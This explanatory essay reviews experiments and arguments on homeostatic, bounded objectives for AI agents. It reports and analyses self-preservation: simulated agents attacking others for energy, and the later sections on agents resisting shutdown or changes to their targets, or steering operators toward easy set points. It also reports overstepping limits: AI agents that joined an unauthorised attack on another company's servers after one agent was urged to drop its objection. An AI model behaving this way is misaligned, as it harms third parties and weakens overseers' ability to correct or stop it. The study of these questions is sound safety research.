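Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta wanted to know whether the runaway behaviour long discussed for reinforcement learners also occurs in language models (*Notable runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*). Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) describe the experiments in full in *BioBlue*. They tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten episodes of 100 steps for each task.

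In the simplest task, each model had to keep one internal level near a target by choosing how many potatoes to eat. The level also changed randomly, falling by 1 per step on average. The model earned 1 point per potato but lost 10 points for every unit of deviation if the level was more than 10 units from the target. The prompt mentioned a range of deviations that carried no penalty, and at each step the model saw its full history of levels, actions and rewards. Both models largely succeeded at this task.

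With two levels to regulate, both models sometimes drove one of them far past its target. In one episode, GPT-4o mini began eating 15 units of the second resource at a time, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with few interruptions until it reached 325. The level of that resource was then almost 11,000 units above its target of 100. Under the published formula, eating 325 units added 325 points, while the excess subtracted about 110,000. In every published step of this episode, the model kept the other level within 10 units of its target, so it had not simply become incoherent.

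The task did not force the models to choose between their needs, because supplies were unlimited and a model could top up both levels in the same step. A program that consumed exactly its current shortfall of each resource would avoid runaway consumption. The models therefore failed to regulate their consumption, and the experiment shows little about how they set priorities.

The only way to reduce an excess was to stop eating and wait. GPT-4o mini did this for a while in another episode, and its second level fell from 48 to 31 units above the target. It then started eating 5 units at nearly every step and finished 131 above. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a milder problem in one episode, eating either 0 or 7 units of each resource for a long stretch.

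Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates. They publish extracts from selected failures and write that some episodes went well from start to finish. In their abstract, they write that the failures emerge "reliably", but *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, a plan for follow-up work, describes the models as flipping "occasionally". With ten episodes per model, any failure rate would be only a rough estimate.

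A further task did require a trade-off. The model could collect at most 10 units per step, divided between two resources, and each extra unit of a resource earned fewer points than the one before. It also lost points if the totals became unequal. In one episode, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first resource from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last 10 units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned 6.3 if it had collected the second resource instead. It lost 460 points for the imbalance in that step alone.

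Adding a prompt sentence that recommended balancing the totals helped but didn't prevent the failures. GPT-4o mini still finished one episode with totals of 125 and 1,105.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. A model may continue the pattern of its recent actions instead of following the original instructions, or its training may have favoured adding rewards together, which makes it easy to neglect one of them. Another version of the *BioBlue* abstract leaves open why the runaway failures occur only with several objectives. One could test the first explanation by hiding the history and showing the model only its current levels, which are enough to do the task.

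No one appears to have published a repeat of these experiments on models released in 2026, so they are poor evidence about current systems. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports a fairly similar test, in which five language models had to make a temperature follow a changing target for about six hours of simulated time, with one decision a minute. Some prompts also told them to use the heater or the fan as little as possible. GPT-4o and Qwen-3 14B did best. But temperature was the only quantity the models had to regulate, so the test doesn't show whether a model can regulate several needs.

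### Trading points against described pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues tested whether the strength of a competing motive changes a model's choice. They told the model that its goal was to maximise points and that picking 1, 2 or 3 would earn it that many. The prompt added that choosing 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain". One version gave the pain's intensity as a number from 1 to 10, and another described it in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second experiment, the prompt said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure instead.

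The researchers ran each version 50 times on nine models. When a version didn't mention pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 every time. On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and switched once it passed a threshold. Each extra point of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.42 for LLaMA 3.1-405b, which responded more gradually.

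Other models had fixed priorities. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain, however mild, but almost always chose points over pleasure. Keeling and colleagues think training models to be harmless and helpful may explain this. Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play, writing that it would not encourage self-harm.

Four of the nine models switched at a threshold in at least one version of the game, and only Command R+ did so in all four. But it went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it didn't rank that word above "extremely intense". Keeling and colleagues caution that their experiment doesn't test whether a model feels anything. It does show that some models can weigh a described penalty according to its severity, which is one part of priority. But no store carried over from one choice to the next, so the models had nothing to regulate.

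### Gathering energy to stay in a simulation

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models in a grid world where the program removed any agent that ran out of energy. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and stepping on an energy source gave 50. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The prompt contained no instruction to survive, but it described how agents would die and included the option to "attack and kill" for energy.

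All the models foraged competently when the program listed the positions of nearby objects. GPT-4.1 collected almost 3,000 units in 200 steps. When food was plentiful, GPT-4o mini agents also reproduced without being told to. Reproducing used 150 units, and most agents did it when they had barely more than that, which left them almost nothing. They seldom died as a result, because they could easily find more food, but this is odd behaviour for an agent with a survival instinct.

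The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source of food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. The paper concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among those that never attacked.

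In another test, an agent received instructions to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. In some trials, the agent first had to cross a poison zone, and the instructions included a warning that it would "die soon" if it stepped there.

| Model | Complied when the path was safe | Complied when the path was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
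| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure, so the models may also have turned back because they judged the task impossible. On average, the models that always complied got less than half as far as most models did on the safe path, possibly because the poison killed them first.

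The paper doesn't state the number of trials. Every percentage in these two tests is a multiple of one-sixth, which is consistent with six trials per model and condition. With so few trials, the figures would be very uncertain.

### Needs in the text and needs in the system

These three studies used the word "pain", "homeostasis" or "energy" for quite different things.

| Study | What the need was | What happened if it went unmet |
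|---|---|---|
| Keeling and colleagues | A sentence about pain or pleasure | Nothing |
| Pihlakas and Kuriakose | A number that the program updated | The program reported a penalty, and the episode continued |
| Masumori and Ikegami | An energy store in a simulated world | The program removed the agent from that world |

Only the energy store met the functionalist definition of a need, because the agent stopped when its energy ran out and could prevent this by foraging. But a shortage did not affect the language model itself. An agent with 1 unit of energy had the same network and memory as one with 300.

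All of these needs also reached the model as text, so its behaviour may depend more on how they are described than on the consequences. Masumori and Ikegami's results suggest this. When they told the agent it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent, although the agent would die under the same conditions. They take the drop as a sign that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, but it fits at least as well with a model that continues a survival story in one case and a game in the other. With six trials in each condition, the difference could also be chance (p = 0.08 on a two-sided exact test).

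A better experiment would keep the text the same and change the consequences. For example, a low battery could shorten the agents' memory in one condition and have no effect in the other. If the agents learned to recharge earlier when a low battery shortened their memory, they would be responding to the need itself.

### Why bounded objectives might be safer

Pihlakas sets out the safety argument in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. It starts from a familiar worry about an AI system that maximises one quantity, such as the number of paperclips, at the expense of everything else. Living things don't usually behave like this, because too much food or heat harms them just as too little does. Pihlakas proposes giving AI systems objectives of the same kind, each with a target and a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation:

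u = −w₁(x₁ − s₁)² − w₂(x₂ − s₂)² − …

Here x₁ is the current value of the first objective, s₁ is its set point and w₁ is its weight. If the set point is 100 paperclips and w₁ is 1, the first paperclip raises u by 199, the hundredth raises it by 1, and the next one lowers it. An agent that has made 100 paperclips therefore has no reason to make more.

Several such objectives should also restrain one another. Suppose each paperclip causes half a unit of disturbance to the agent's surroundings, and the set point for disturbance is zero. With equal weights, the agent does best by making 80 paperclips, which causes 40 units of disturbance. If it instead gained 1 point per paperclip and lost 1 per unit of disturbance, each paperclip would add a net half point, so the agent would keep making them indefinitely.

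The strength of the restraint depends on the weights. To keep the disturbance down to 10 units, the designer has to weight it 16 times as heavily as paperclips, and the agent then makes only 20 paperclips. Pihlakas accepts that some limits, such as not killing people, may need an extremely high weight or strict priority over other objectives.

Pihlakas concludes from these two premises that an agent whose objectives are all satisfied will rest instead of looking for further improvements, which limits the damage it can do. Such an agent should also have little reason to stop people from changing its goals or switching it off.

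The argument applies to an agent that actually minimises these deviations. Describing the targets to a language model doesn't make it such an agent, as the runaway episodes in *BioBlue* show. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training models on concave utilities might help, but they didn't test this.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador addresses this gap in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026). He discusses an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. One agent wrote that they should not do unauthorised harm, but went back to work when another agent urged it to. Zador distinguishes knowing from caring. A system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and it cares if the fact changes what it does. By these definitions, he argues,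 the agents knew the attack was harmful but did not care.

Zador proposes learning from biological brains, in which "a small set of wants maintains durable control over a much larger cognitive system". Hunger seems to have this kind of control over mice, but it also made the mice in Kamath's study more willing to face danger. Such control can therefore make an agent bolder as well as more restrained, and it is safe only if the wants are the right ones.

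### Can a bounded agent ever be sure it has enough?

An agent with a bounded target may still put unlimited effort into making certain that it has met the target. The squared penalty encourages this, because the expected penalty has two parts:

average of (x − s)² = (average of x − s)² + variance of x

The variance measures the agent's uncertainty. If its best estimate is exactly 100 paperclips but its count is typically off by 3, its expected penalty is 9. If counting again reduces the typical error to 1, the penalty falls to 1, and with an error of 0.1 it falls to 0.01. Each check helps less than the one before but always helps a little, so if checking has no downside, the agent keeps checking indefinitely.

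Pihlakas recognises a version of this problem, in which an AI devotes the universe's resources to confirming that it is safe, and proposes giving safety checks diminishing returns. Diminishing returns alone aren't quite enough, because the paperclip example already has them. The agent also needs a level of confidence at which it can stop checking, or a penalty for each check. If the penalty in the example were 0.5 points, the agent would make the two checks described above and then stop, since a third could gain it at most 0.01 points. Other objectives can supply this penalty, but only if they cover whatever the agent uses up. If none of them covers electricity, the agent can use it without penalty.

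Recurring needs create a similar problem over time. Pihlakas notes that an objective can be bounded at each moment but unbounded over a lifetime. An agent that needs water every day may hoard it or keep others away from it to secure its supply for years ahead.

One reply is that the agent needn't plan so far ahead, because people may change its set points in the meantime. A designer can shorten its planning horizon by lowering the discount factor, although regulation itself requires some foresight. In the food-and-water world, a round trip takes 8 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 8 steps away keeps 43 per cent of its weight, while one 100 steps away keeps less than 0.003 per cent. Such an agent could plan its next trip and have almost no reason to hoard for the distant future. This works less well if the agent has to prepare for some needs months in advance, such as by ordering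 a spare part.

### Would it resist being switched off?

An agent with viability variables has to keep running to regulate them. If it anticipates shortages well, it could learn to treat a person who wants to disconnect its charger as another cause of shortage, like a drought, even without a fear of death or an explicit goal of survival.

Whether it would also resist shutdown depends on how the designer scores being switched off. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, a fed agent has a drive of 0 now, and a hungry one has a drive of 5. If either stays on, its drive will be 1 from the next step onwards. If it is switched off, it receives no further reward. The table shows the reward each would receive by staying on.

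| Reward at each step | Fed agent | Hungry agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in drive | −1 | 4 |
| Minus the current drive | −10 | −10 |
| 1 for every step it runs | 10 | 10 |

The agent has a reason to avoid shutdown if the number is positive and to welcome it if the number is negative. With the drive-reduction reward, the agent would accept shutdown after a meal but not before. An agent rewarded for survival would always prefer to stay on, while one penalised for its drive at every step would always prefer to be off and might even switch itself off to escape a shortage.

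If the agent's reward doesn't distinguish being switched off from dying, a large penalty for death gives it a strong reason to resist its operator. The designer can score shutdown separately, but too high a score would make the agent seek shutdown. The language-model experiments provide little evidence about this problem, because none of them gave a human operator an off switch.

Pihlakas replies that a homeostatic agent expects its set points to change and, once satisfied, has little reason to prevent this. But whether it has a reason depends on which set points it uses to judge the future. If its target is 100 paperclips and someone wants to raise it to 200, the agent will lose 10,000 points by its current standard, so it has a reason to object. If it instead judges each moment by the set points that apply then, it has no such reason, but it may try to get people to choose targets that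 are easy to meet. Pihlakas writes that an agent should neither resist such changes nor induce them, and acknowledges that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

Two further suggestions are to include "be agreeable" and "avoid harming the human operators" among the agent's objectives, and to slow a system down gradually when people depend on it too much to shut it off. Both could help, but being agreeable would have to outweigh the agent's other needs even when those needs are most urgent.

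A simpler option is to give an objective an "enough" point without making it a need of the agent. An agent told to make 100 paperclips can keep functioning if it makes only 90. A designer can therefore get most of the benefits Pihlakas describes without giving the agent viability variables. The agent might still resist shutdown until it finished its task, but it would have no recurring needs afterwards. The designer can't avoid such needs so easily in a robot that has to maintain a battery.

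### Who chooses the targets?

Someone also has to decide which variables the agent regulates and how to measure them. Natural selection shaped animals' needs, but no comparable process has tested a list of objectives meant to protect people. A bounded agent may do unlimited damage to something that isn't on the list.

Listing a variable may not protect people if the designer measures it at the wrong level. Pihlakas gives the example of a large discrepancy that affects a whole group but looks small for each individual. With squared penalties, one deviation of 10 units gives a penalty of 100, but ten deviations of 1 unit give a total of only 10. An agent could therefore reduce its penalty by spreading the same harm across more people.
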